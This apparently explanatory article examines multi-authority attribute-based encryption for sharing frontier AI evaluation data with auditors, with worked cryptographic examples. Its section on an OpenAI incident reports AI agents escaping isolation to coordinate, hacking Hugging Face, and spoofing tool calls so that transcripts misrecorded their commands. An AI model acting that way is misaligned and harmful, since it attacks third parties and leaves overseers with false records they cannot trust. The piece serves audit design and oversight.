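# Multi-authority attribute-based encryption for sharing frontier AI evaluation data with independent auditors

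## What is evaluation evidence, and how do outside auditors get to read it?

Multi-authority attribute-based encryption (MA-ABE) lets a reader open a file only if they satisfy a rule, such as "accredited and security-cleared", and several independent bodies each vouch that the reader meets one part of it. Cryptographers designed it for organisations that want to share data without trusting any one of them with all the keys. It might be useful in auditing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer, the company that builds such a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and these tests produce records. An auditor, an outside person or organisation that checks the developer's safety claims, needs to read at least some of those records. Many are too sensitive to publish, or even to show to every auditor. MA-ABE might let each auditor open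 only the files they are entitled to read.

Nobody seems to have proposed using attribute-based encryption for AI audits yet. In December 2026, one search of a preprint archive and one of the wider web found no paper or deployment that does so, though two searches can easily miss something. The closest result, *Auditable Homomorphic-based Decentralized Collaborative AI with Attribute-based Differential Privacy* (2024), uses the technique in a collaborative AI system and doesn't involve outside auditors. Existing cryptographic proposals for AI audits rely on other tools. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), for instance, the developer and the auditor load the model and the tests into protected hardware, which runs the tests and attests to the results. Any judgement on MA-ABE for AI audits therefore has to draw on separate literatures on cryptography and auditing.

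### What the evidence consists of

Evaluation evidence consists of the transcripts, logs, scores, methods and internal reports that a developer accumulates when it tests a model. The transcript of a single run records the task, the model's output, the commands the model issued to other software ("tool calls") and often its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working toward an answer. A score summarizes many runs as a number. Reports describe how the testers worked and what result would have worried them.

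*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades how much evaluation evidence a developer might disclose. At the "minimal" grade, the auditor gets only assertions. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The "substantial" grade adds a description of the methods, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. Only at the "comprehensive" grade does the auditor see full internal reports, analyses of how well the safeguards work, and transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

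An auditor can't tell from a low score alone on a test of dangerous knowledge whether the model lacks the knowledge, the testers prompted the model poorly, or they ran the test with the safety filters switched on. The transcripts can help the auditor distinguish between these explanations.

Developers hold transcripts back partly to protect trade secrets. A transcript can show how the developer builds its scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and an auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to the next. As Charnock and colleagues point out, detailed transcripts may also contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and a leak could do real harm. Personal data is another concern. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists it with trade secrets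 among the things that access can expose.

An auditor may want to hide its test questions from the developer, because a question loses its value once the developer can train a model on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most schemes for private audits protect only the model's owner. One scheme they discuss would have the owner read and approve all of the auditor's code. MA-ABE does not protect the auditor's tests when the developer does the encrypting, because the developer can already read whatever it encrypts.

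The public needs a conclusion it can believe. Ordinary people gain nothing from being able to download a transcript about pathogens, and they may be badly harmed if someone else downloads it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more will not give the public such a conclusion, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. They propose that an independent auditor read the confidential material and publish a judgement on it.

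### How auditors get access now

Outside auditors mostly get to read little evaluation evidence. In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only send queries to a model and read its answers. Custom, confidential contracts set the terms, and regulators and the public rarely saw them. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. Participation was voluntary, so evaluators depended on the goodwill of the company they were examining.

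Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define that word.

| Access level | Access to the model | Evaluation evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries and answers, including chains of thought and versions without safety training | Assertions about internal tests, including conflicting results |
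| AL2, "state of the art" | Also word probabilities and the ability to train the model further on the auditor's data | Detailed description of methods, alongside the reported results |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also the model's internal workings | Full internal reports and transcripts, and analyses of the safeguards |

They think developers could offer AL2 today and treat AL3 as experimental. This matters for encryption because auditors receive the material that most needs protection only at AL3. Little of what they receive at AL1 is worth encrypting.

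Brundage and colleagues go further and argue for "deep, secure" access. They say access must be deep because an accurate audit can still mislead if its scope is too narrow. For example, an auditor may find a company's main product well controlled and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. They would therefore give auditors access to incident reports, decision logs, records of computing use and the staff themselves, in proportion to the risk and to the confidence that the audit is meant to give. To keep this access secure, they propose contracts with penalties, monitored laptops, work on the developer's premises, and methods borrowed from other fields, such as the "clean rooms" used in corporate mergers. They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of the company.

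Dividing the evidence into compartments can conflict with the argument for depth, because auditors who each see only one part of a company may misjudge the whole. Someone therefore needs to view the evidence across compartments. Brundage and colleagues would give this job to a lead auditor, who combines the specialists' findings. Under an encryption scheme, the lead auditor would presumably need enough keys to open nearly everything, which would make them the most attractive target for bribery or hacking.

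### What can go wrong when outsiders have access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most systematic account of the dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. They name seven security risks and estimate how much each kind of access contributes to them. The right-hand column gives their rating for access to evaluation data and results.

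| Risk | What happens | Rating for evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary obtains a working copy of the model | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the developer's methods to build something similar | Medium |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for example with poisoned training data | Low |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets round the model's safety controls | Medium |
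| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | High |
| Credential compromise | An adversary steals an auditor's passwords or keys | Medium |
| Access persistence | An auditor's access stays live after it should have ended | Not applicable |

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks, and rate evaluation data's contribution to it as low. Overall, they place evaluation data among the least risky things to share. They call the ratings indicative, and a file of biology transcripts surely deserves a higher risk rating than a table of benchmark scores.

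Accidental exposure, the only risk rated "high" in the column, is the one encryption handles best, though its protection is limited. If a developer leaves an encrypted file in an open folder, a stranger who finds it can't read it. But Hurel and colleagues illustrate accidental exposure with Meta's LLaMA model, which the company distributed to approved researchers in 2023 and which then appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. Encryption does not prevent that kind of leak if it comes from someone entitled to open the file. Stolen credentials also remain a problem, because a thief can use a decryption key much like a password. Access persistence becomes a risk for evaluation data once the evidence is stored as encrypted files, because an old key keeps opening old files until someone finds a way to stop it.

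Hurel and colleagues suggest controls that include tiering access by an evaluator's clearance or by the scope of the evaluation. This is close to an attribute-based rule, but they give this control to the developer alone, whereas MA-ABE would give part of it to outside bodies.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of outsiders reading raw evidence followed an incident in July 2026. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.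 Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one.

The parties agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for putting things right. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a dump of the agents' message board that held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved or pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and sometimes got it. In the terms of Charnock and colleagues, this was something like AL3 access for transcripts and no access to the main model.

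OpenAI placed its tightest controls on what the investigators could publish. It could redact any non-public information from the public report except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. It also limited the public report to thirty quotations from raw chains of thought. The private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators kept the right to state at the top of the report whether important material had been left out without being described, and they wrote that none had, except where the report noted it. Encryption cannot enforce terms like these because it only controls who can open a file. Once an auditor has read the file, only contracts and professional duty govern what the auditor repeats.

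Encryption also does not ensure that the evidence is complete. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check requires access to both the messages and the transcripts, so neither auditor could have done it if an access rule had given the messages to one and the transcripts to the other.

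Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, the agents had spoofed tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the spoofing the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot, though METR expects the true share of affected transcripts to be somewhat higher. The agents tampered with the record as it was being made, so if OpenAI had then encrypted it, an auditor with the right keys would have recovered the same false lines.

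Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model. The developer's own systems did this work, so the text did not reach anyone new. An auditor who decrypted the same files elsewhere and passed them to another company's model would be sharing them with a system that no access rule covered.

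### Locking a file under a rule

The simplest kind of encryption is symmetric, which means that one secret key, a long random number, both scrambles and unscrambles a file. It is fast, but the sender has to get the key to the reader without anyone else seeing it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by giving each reader a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it and which the reader keeps secret. Because public-key methods are slow on large files, engineers combine the two. The developer generates a new symmetric key for each file, called the file key, and encrypts the file with it, then encrypts the file key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, with the reader's public key.

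To share a file with ten auditors, the developer can encrypt ten copies of the file key, one for each auditor. This works well, and much secure file sharing uses some version of it. But the developer must know every reader in advance, must encrypt another copy of the key for each new one, and alone decides who gets access.

Attribute-based encryption replaces the list of names with a policy. An attribute is a fact about an auditor, such as "accredited". An authority is a body that checks such facts and issues keys for them. Each authority creates a secret master key and publishes a matching public key. When it is satisfied that an auditor has the attribute, it uses the master key to make an attribute key for that auditor. The developer writes a policy over attributes and encrypts the file key under it, using only the authorities' public keys. Any auditor whose attribute keys satisfy the policy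 can recover the file key and open the file. An auditor who gains accreditation a year later can open last year's files without any action by the developer.

The access policy is built into the encrypted file itself, so no server checks credentials and there is no administrator to bribe or overrule. There is also nobody to log who opened which file, and such a log is one of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The authorities gain real power, because whoever holds the master key for "accredited" can make that attribute key for anyone, whether or not they qualify.

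### Three authorities and three files

Suppose that three bodies each vouch for one attribute of an auditor. An accreditation body issues keys for "accredited", a clearance office for "cleared", and a conflicts-of-interest registrar for "independent", which here means having no financial stake in the developer. These bodies are invented, but Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme for auditors and for public registers of their conflicts of interest, and they expect that the most demanding audits may require security clearances.

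The developer has three files to share.

| File | Contents | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | Transcripts of biology tests | "accredited" and "cleared" and "independent" |
| File 2 | Logs of what AI agents did during testing | Any two of the three attributes |
| File 3 | Summary scores | "accredited" |

An auditor with all three attributes can open everything, while one who is only accredited can open just the summary scores. An auditor who is cleared and independent but not accredited can read the agent logs but not the summary scores, even though the scores are much less sensitive. This happens because the encryption applies each policy exactly as the developer wrote it, and access to the logs does not automatically include access to the scores. A developer who wants everyone who can read the logs to be able to read the scores has to write the policy that way.

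This kind of encryption is hard to build because it must stop auditors from gaining access by combining their keys. In the example, suppose one auditor is accredited and cleared, and another is only independent. Neither may read File 1, but together they hold a key for every attribute in its policy. Combining those keys must not let them decrypt the file, even though the three authorities may never have communicated with one another.

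## How does encryption with several key-issuing authorities work?

*Improving Privacy and Security in Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (Chase and Chow, 2009) explains why the simplest multi-authority scheme, which splits one decryption secret between the authorities, fails. Suppose the secret is the sum of two numbers, a and b. The accreditation body gives every accredited auditor a key made from a, the clearance office gives every cleared auditor a key made from b, and decryption requires both. An auditor who is only accredited can do half of the decryption, one who is only cleared can do the other half, and together they can open the file.

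A secure scheme has to tie each key to one auditor, so that an auditor can combine keys from different authorities but cannot combine them with another auditor's keys. This is fairly easy when one authority issues all the keys but much harder when the authorities never communicate, and cryptographers took about six years to achieve it without a central body.

### From one authority to many

Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed attribute-based encryption in 2005. In their scheme, a single authority issues every key, and anyone who has at least a set number of the attributes listed on a file can decrypt it. *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* (Chase, 2007) gives the example of a file that can be decrypted by anyone with two of three Rhode Island credentials: a driver's licence, a voter registration and a student card from Brown University.

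When a rule requires two attributes, the method encodes the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each attribute key contains the height of one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point isn't enough to find the crossing. To prevent collusion, the authority draws a different line for every user, but all the lines cross the axis at the same height.

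Suppose the secret is 7 and there are two users, Ann and Ben. Ann's line rises by 2 at each step, so the keys for attributes 1 and 2 contain 9 and 11, which lead back to 7. Ben's line rises by 5, so Ben's key for attribute 2 contains 17. If they combine Ann's 9 with Ben's 17, they get a line that crosses the axis at 1, which is useless. (The real scheme hides these heights in exponents, so users never see them.)

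Since one body has to draw the whole line, it must check driving records, electoral rolls and university enrolment. Sahai and Waters asked whether several authorities could divide the work. Chase showed that they could and introduced the global identifier, a single name under which a user receives keys from every authority. Each authority uses a secret function to turn this name into a number that looks random. A central authority, which knows all the secret functions, gives the user a correction that brings the total to a fixed value. If that value is 20, Ann might receive 6 and 3 from two authorities and a correction of 11, while Ben receives 2 and 15 and a correction of 3. If they combine Ann's 6 with Ben's 15, neither correction brings the total to 20.

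In Chase's scheme, the central authority does not certify any attributes, but it can decrypt every file. If the scheme were used for AI audits, a single theft of the authority's secret key could expose the evidence of every developer that used the system.

Chase and Chow removed the central authority, using an idea that Waters suggested. Each pair of authorities agrees on a secret seed and uses it to turn an auditor's global identifier into a number. One of the pair adds this number to the auditor's key and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel across the full set of authorities without a correction from a central authority. The scheme is secure if at least two authorities are honest.

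However, the cancellation only works for someone with keys from every authority. The scheme could therefore require all three attributes, as File 1 does, but it could not accept any two of the three, as File 2 does. All the authorities must also be online together to set up the system, and they must repeat the setup whenever one joins or leaves (*User Collusion Avoidance Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Key-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, 2016). If another country wanted to add its own accreditation body, every existing authority would have to take part in a new setup.

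*Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lewko and Waters, 2011) removed these restrictions. In its scheme, any organisation can become an authority by publishing a public key, without contacting the other authorities or knowing that they exist. A policy can combine attributes from any of these authorities with AND and OR.

They also describe an easier way to get the same flexibility. Each authority signs a certificate for the user, who exchanges the certificates at a central office for an ordinary single-authority key. This requires no new cryptography, but everyone has to trust the central office, and its failure would compromise the whole system. If the parties to an audit all trusted such an office, they would have much less reason to use the more complicated scheme.

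### Rules on files and rules on keys

In the example with three files, the developer attaches the policy to the file, and the auditors' keys represent attributes. Cryptographers call this ciphertext-policy encryption (a ciphertext is an encrypted file). In key-policy encryption, the developer instead labels the file with attributes, such as "biology" and "transcript", and an authority issues an auditor a key that contains a rule, such as "biology and transcript". Chase and Chow work only with key-policy encryption and classify the original Sahai-Waters scheme as key-policy. Lewko and Waters's scheme is ciphertext-policy.

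The choice between key-policy and ciphertext-policy encryption affects who controls access. With key-policy encryption, the authorities decide which kinds of file each auditor can read, and the developer only labels the files. This might suit a regulator that assigns each auditor a scope, though a developer could keep a file from auditors by mislabeling it. Developers currently control access to their evidence, so they would probably prefer ciphertext-policy encryption, which lets them write the access rules.

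### Hidden exponents and pairings

Lewko and Waters's scheme uses a group, which is a set whose elements can be multiplied together to give other elements of the set. It starts from one fixed, public element *g*, and *g^a* means *a* copies of *g* multiplied together. Anyone who knows *a* can compute *g^a* quickly, but on suitable elliptic curves nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *g^a* when *a* is a very large random number. An authority can therefore publish *g^a* while keeping the number *a* secret.

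Anyone can still add hidden exponents, because multiplying g^a by g^b gives g^(a+b). But nobody knows a practical way to multiply hidden exponents, which would mean computing g^(ab) from g^a and g^b alone.

A pairing partly gets round this. It is a map, written e, that takes two elements of the group and returns an element of a second group, the target group:

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

The pairing multiplies the two hidden exponents without revealing them. It can do this only once, because its result lies in the target group and the pairing does not accept elements of that group as inputs. An auditor can therefore multiply a number hidden in a key by a number hidden in a file, but cannot then multiply the result by a third hidden number.

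The scheme also needs a public hash function, H, which turns any global identifier into an element of the group. Every authority computes the same H(Ann) from Ann's identifier, so they can all use it in their keys for Ann without communicating. H(Ann) replaces the personal line that a single authority would draw for her.

The security proof treats H as a random oracle, which means it assumes that H assigns a truly random element to each new name and that everyone who looks up the same name gets the same element. No real hash function is truly random, so the proof applies to an idealised version of the scheme. Nearly all multi-authority schemes have this weakness. Datta, Tomida and Vanjani, in *Fully Adaptive Decentralized MA-ABE* (2025), know of only one that avoids random oracles, and it relies on a strong assumption, some variants of which have recently come under attack. *Decentralized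 Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (2025) presents a different kind of scheme that doesn't use pairings but still hashes the global identifier to tie a user's keys together.

### Turning a policy into a matrix

When the developer encrypts a file, it chooses a random secret number s and splits it into shares, one for each attribute in the policy. The shares for any set of attributes that satisfies the policy must add up to s, perhaps after each is multiplied by a known weight. The shares for any other set must reveal nothing about s.

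The developer does this with a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each attribute. A set of attributes satisfies the policy exactly when some weighted sum of its rows equals (1, 0, ..., 0). Venema (2018), in *Decentralized Attribute-Based Encryption for DECODE*, traces this link between policies and matrices to a 1996 thesis by Amos Beimel. The link holds for every monotone policy, meaning one where a reader never loses access by gaining an attribute.

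For "accredited AND cleared", the matrix is:

| Attribute | Row |
|---|---|
| Accredited | (1, 1) |
| Cleared | (0, −1) |

The two rows add up to (1, 0), but neither row can produce it alone, so an auditor needs both attributes to satisfy the policy.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the developer picks 4 as the random number. To compute each share, the developer multiplies a row by the pair (7, 4), entry by entry, and adds the results. The "accredited" share is 1 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 11, and the "cleared" share is 0 × 7 − 1 × 4 = −4. The two shares add up to 7, the secret. An auditor who knew only the 11 would learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret gives 11 for some choice of the random number.

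Lewko and Waters's procedure turns any combination of ANDs and ORs into a matrix of this kind. It starts with the single number 1 and works inward from the outermost part of the policy. An OR passes its row unchanged to both branches. An AND adds a column, then gives one branch its own row with a 1 at the end and the other branch zeros with a −1 at the end. For File 1's policy, "accredited AND cleared AND independent", this produces the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which add up to (1, 0, 0).

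The developer then uses the same matrix to split the number 0 into one more set of shares. If the random number this time is 5, it multiplies the rows by (0, 5) and gets 5 for "accredited" and −5 for "cleared". These blinding shares cancel for an auditor who holds both attribute keys, and they stop different auditors from pooling their keys.

### The five algorithms

First, a body that everyone trusts runs the global setup. It chooses and publishes the group, the element g and the hash function H. It plays no further part and never issues keys.

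Each authority then runs its own setup. For each attribute it controls, it picks two random numbers, α and y, as its master key and publishes e(g, g)^α and g^y as the public key. In the example, the accreditation body has the secrets α₁ and y₁, and the clearance office has α₂ and y₂.

To issue an attribute key, an authority checks that the auditor has the attribute and computes:

K = g^α · H(GID)^y

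Here GID is the auditor's global identifier. The factor g^α removes a mask from the encrypted file, and the factor H(GID)^y ties the key to one auditor. Ann, who is accredited and cleared, receives g^α₁ · H(Ann)^y₁ from the accreditation body and g^α₂ · H(Ann)^y₂ from the clearance office.

To encrypt, the developer needs only the public keys. Let M be the file key, written as an element of the target group. The developer hides it by computing C₀ = M · e(g, g)^s, which in the example is M · e(g, g)^7. Anyone who can work out e(g, g)^7 can divide it out and recover M. For each row of the matrix, the developer also picks a fresh random number r and produces three more elements:

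| Part | For "accredited" | For "cleared" | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | e(g, g)^(11 + α₁r₁) | e(g, g)^(−4 + α₂r₂) | Contains the share of 7, behind a mask |
| C₂ | g^r₁ | g^r₂ | Lets a key holder remove the mask |
| C₃ | g^(y₁r₁ + 5) | g^(y₂r₂ − 5) | Contains the blinding share of 0 |

The developer can compute all of these without knowing α or y. For example, it computes e(g, g)^(α₁r₁) by raising the published value e(g, g)^α₁ to the power r₁.

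To decrypt, Ann works on one row at a time and computes:

C₁ · e(H(Ann), C₃) / e(K, C₂)

Pairing the key K with C₂ gives e(g, g)^(αr) · e(H(Ann), g)^(yr). Dividing by this takes the mask αr off C₁, but it brings in an unwanted term in yr. Pairing H(Ann) with C₃ supplies the same term and cancels it, and leaves the blinding share behind. Ann ends up with one result for each row:

- Accredited: e(g, g)^11 · e(H(Ann), g)^5
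- Cleared: e(g, g)^(−4) · e(H(Ann), g)^(−5)

When Ann multiplies these results, the exponents add, so 11 and −4 make 7, while 5 and −5 make 0. The H(Ann) terms disappear and e(g, g)^7 remains. Ann divides C₀ by it to recover the file key and opens the file. Ann never learns 11, −4 or 7, because they stay in the exponents.

### Why auditors cannot combine their keys

Now suppose that Ann is only accredited and Ben is only cleared. Ann can still compute the "accredited" result. Ben's result for "cleared" is e(g, g)^(−4) · e(H(Ben), g)^(−5). When they multiply the two, they get:

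e(g, g)^7 · e(H(Ann), g)^5 · e(H(Ben), g)^(−5)

The shares combine to give 7, but the exponents 5 and −5 in the blinding terms do not cancel because their bases, H(Ann) and H(Ben), are different.

For example, suppose H(Ann) is g^3 and H(Ben) is g^8, although in reality nobody would know these exponents. If Ann had both attributes, she would get 11 + 5 × 3 = 26 from the "accredited" row and −4 − 5 × 3 = −19 from the "cleared" row, which add up to 7. Ben's "cleared" row gives −4 − 5 × 8 = −44. If Ann and Ben combine her "accredited" result with his "cleared" result, they get 26 − 44 = −18 instead of 7.

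Ann and Ben might try to get round this by weighting the two results differently, but only a weight of 1 on each turns the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) into (1, 0). They could also use Ben's key as though it belonged to Ann, pairing H(Ann) instead of H(Ben) with C₃. The blinding terms would then match, but the terms in y₂r₂ would no longer cancel.

They could also try to compute the leftover blinding and divide it out. The blinding share is hidden in C₃ behind y₁r₁. To remove y₁r₁ in the form they need, they would have to multiply the three hidden exponents y₁, r₁ and the one that separates H(Ann) from H(Ben), but a pairing multiplies only two. Cryptographers call this obstacle the bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem and know of no efficient way to solve it on well-chosen curves. Guessing would not work either, because the blinding share is a random number from an enormous range, unlike the 5 in the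 example.

The scheme's security depends on nobody knowing the exponent behind a hashed name. Suppose Ann knew that H(Ann) was g^3. Ann could then cube the published value g^y₁ to get H(Ann)^y₁, divide that out of the attribute key, and be left with g^α₁. With g^α₁, Ann could unmask C₁ and get e(g, g)^11 without any blinding. If Ben did the same for "cleared", the two could multiply their results and open the file. Replacing H with a simpler formula could therefore break the scheme. Lewko and Waters consider one replacement, based on a polynomial of degree d, that would avoid the need for a random oracle. They reject it because any d + 1 users could collude successfully.

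The protection also depends on how the authorities check names. Chase requires that no user can claim someone else's global identifier and that every authority can verify it. If Ann could enrol with the accreditation body and Ben with the clearance office under the same identifier, they could combine their keys. Inconsistent identifiers would lock out honest auditors. If the accreditation body enrolled an auditing firm under the firm's name and the clearance office enrolled the firm's staff under their own names, the keys would not combine, and nobody at the firm could open a file that required both attributes.

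None of this stops an auditor who is entitled to a file from sharing it. If Ann had both attributes, she could lend Ben both attribute keys or send him the file key, which is the same for every reader. Lewko and Waters prove only that auditors cannot open a file by pooling their keys if none of them is entitled to it. The proof covers any number of colluding users and some cases of corrupt authorities.

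### Limits of the 2011 scheme

Lewko and Waters built their scheme in a composite-order group, whose size N is the product of three large primes. Such a group contains three smaller groups. The scheme operates almost entirely in one of them, and the other two are used for the security proof. Elements from different smaller groups have no effect on each other when paired, so the proof can add extra components to a key or an encrypted file without changing what an ordinary user sees.

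An ordinary key can open both ordinary and altered files, but an altered key can open only ordinary ones. The proof alters the file first and then the attacker's keys, one user at a time. At each step, it shows that an attacker who noticed the change could solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. By the end, none of the attacker's keys can open the file, and the proof can replace its contents with a random message.

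This allows a strong proof but makes the scheme slow. N has to be too large for anyone to factor, and Rouselakis and Waters, in *Efficient Statically-Secure Large-Universe Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (2015), say that the size of N alone can make some operations more than ten times slower. The global setup is also sensitive, because whoever runs it chooses the three primes, and the proof does not hold against someone who knows them. The parties to an audit would need a setup body that could convince both developers and authorities that it had destroyed the primes.

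Another restriction is that each attribute can appear only once in a policy. Rouselakis and Waters know of no attack on policies that break this rule, but the proof does not cover them. An authority can allow repeats by creating several copies of each attribute, which makes its keys larger. In their example, an authority with 20 attributes, each of which may appear up to 10 times in a policy, would have public parameters 200 times as large as they would otherwise need to be.

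The policy for File 2, which opens for any two of the three attributes, runs into this rule when written with AND and OR. It becomes "(accredited AND cleared) OR (accredited AND independent) OR (cleared AND independent)", which uses every attribute twice. *Efficient Generation of Linear Secret Sharing Scheme Matrices from Threshold Access Trees* (Liu, Cao and Wong, 2010) gives a procedure that handles "any t of n" rules directly and produces smaller matrices. For File 2, the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) are enough, one for each attribute. For example, twice the first row minus the second gives (1, 0), and the other two pairs can also be combined to give (1, 0).

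Finally, an authority has to list its attributes in advance, because each attribute needs its own α and y. A clearance office that issued a separate attribute for every month, such as "cleared, March 2027", would have to keep publishing new public keys.

### What Rouselakis and Waters changed

Rouselakis and Waters moved the scheme to a prime-order group, whose size is a single prime. This is faster and removes the secret primes from the global setup. Chase and Chow had also used prime-order groups, and noted that these groups have no hidden structure, so authorities can generate them from a public random string.

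They also let an authority use one pair of secrets, α and y, for all its attributes. To keep the attributes apart, they added a second hash function, F, which turns the name of an attribute into a group element. An attribute key now has two parts, where u is the attribute's name and t is a fresh random number:

K = g^α · H(GID)^y · F(u)^t and K′ = g^t

Each row of the encrypted file gains a matching part, F(u)^r. During decryption, the terms in F cancel if the key and the row are for the same attribute; otherwise they remain and decryption fails. Without these terms, a key for "accredited in cybersecurity" would also work as a key for "accredited in biology", because the same authority would have made both from the same secrets. Any string of text can now serve as an attribute, including one that contains a date, and the developer can use the same attribute in a policy any number of times.

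Rouselakis and Waters accepted a weaker proof to get these improvements. It establishes only static security, where the attacker has to choose its target policy, the authorities it will corrupt and all the keys it will request before it sees any honest authority's public key. A real attacker would make these choices during the attack. Nobody has shown that doing so helps break the scheme, but the proof does not rule it out.

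The proof also relies on a less familiar "q-type" assumption, which is that a problem stays hard even when the attacker receives a list of related group elements that gets longer as a number q increases. The proof needs q to be at least as large as the policy's matrix. Datta, Komargodski and Waters (2021), in *Decentralized Multi-Authority ABE for NC1 from Computational-BDH*, object that known attacks on such problems get faster as q grows, so a system that allows more complicated policies needs larger parameters throughout. The increase should be small for audit policies like those in the example, whose matrices have only two or three rows. Datta and colleagues also report that in earlier work they found and repaired a gap in one of the 2015 proof's lemmas.

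Their own scheme replaces the q-type assumption with the bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem, which is older and better understood. But it is still only statically secure, and the setup must fix a maximum policy size. The public keys and encrypted files grow with that maximum, even when a policy is short. Each attribute can again appear in a policy only once, or up to a limit fixed in advance.

More recent work avoids most of these compromises. Datta, Tomida and Vanjani show that the 2011 scheme, with small changes and a reorganised proof, remains secure even when the attacker chooses during the attack which authorities to corrupt. They also give a version in prime-order groups that relies on standard assumptions, and extend it to let policies reuse attributes. This version needs six pairings for each attribute an auditor uses to decrypt, compared with three in Rouselakis and Waters's scheme.

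## Which access rules can it enforce on evaluation evidence?

An encryption scheme can enforce an audit rule only if the rule is written as a formula over attributes. The Lewko-Waters and Rouselakis-Waters schemes accept any combination of AND, OR and "at least t of n". Rouselakis and Waters give the example of US military and defence organisations that each want to manage their own credentials. Under a single-authority scheme, a policy that used credentials from two of them would force one to cede control to the other or to a third party. Audits raise the same problem, since a security service is unlikely to let an accreditation body issue clearances.

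Rules about who an auditor is mostly fit this form. Rules about what the auditor does with a file mostly don't.

### Turning audit rules into policies

An attribute needs a precise name. In *Systematizing core properties of pairing-based attribute-based encryption*, Venema, Alpár and Hoepman (2022) suggest writing it as a type and a value, such as "profession: doctor", because "doctor" alone could also mean someone with a PhD. "Cleared" is just as vague unless the label includes which government granted the clearance and at what level.

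The table translates some typical audit rules. Brundage and colleagues discuss most of them, including specialist knowledge of biological and chemical risks, export controls that may stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, and limits on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client.

| Audit rule | Attribute | What the authority has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the subject | "expertise: biosecurity" | Which training or experience counts |
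| The auditor may see secret material | "clearance: UK, secret" | Whether the auditor passes vetting |
| Export law allows disclosure | "export: US biology data" | The auditor's nationality and any licence |
| The auditor is assigned to this audit | "audit 14: specialist" | Whether the appointment is genuine |
| The auditor held the role at the time | "audit 14: specialist, March 2027" | When the appointment began and ended |
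| The auditor does not depend on the developer's fees | "fees from developer: under 15%" | What the firm's accounts show |

The encryption treats the last of these, "under 15%", only as a label and does no arithmetic on it. The authority reads the accounts and decides whether to issue the key. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they suspect AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

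They also propose that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the developer, while other members of the team need only disclose theirs. As a policy, this becomes:

("audit 14: lead" AND "equity: none") OR ("audit 14: specialist" AND "equity: disclosed")

Facts that belong together have to go into a single attribute, such as "audit 14: lead", because one auditor's keys always combine. If that attribute were split into "lead" and "audit 14", an auditor who leads audit 9 and is a specialist on audit 14 would hold both keys and could open files meant only for the lead on audit 14. Dates need the same care. If "March 2027" were a separate attribute, any key for that month would satisfy it, even one issued for another audit.

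Brundage and colleagues expect specialist firms to pool their skills, so one member of a team might know about pathogens while another has the clearance. A policy that requires both attributes would lock out both people. If the developer wants two people to open a file together, it can split the file key into two random numbers that add up to the key and encrypt each under a different policy. However, an auditor who satisfies both policies could still open the file alone.

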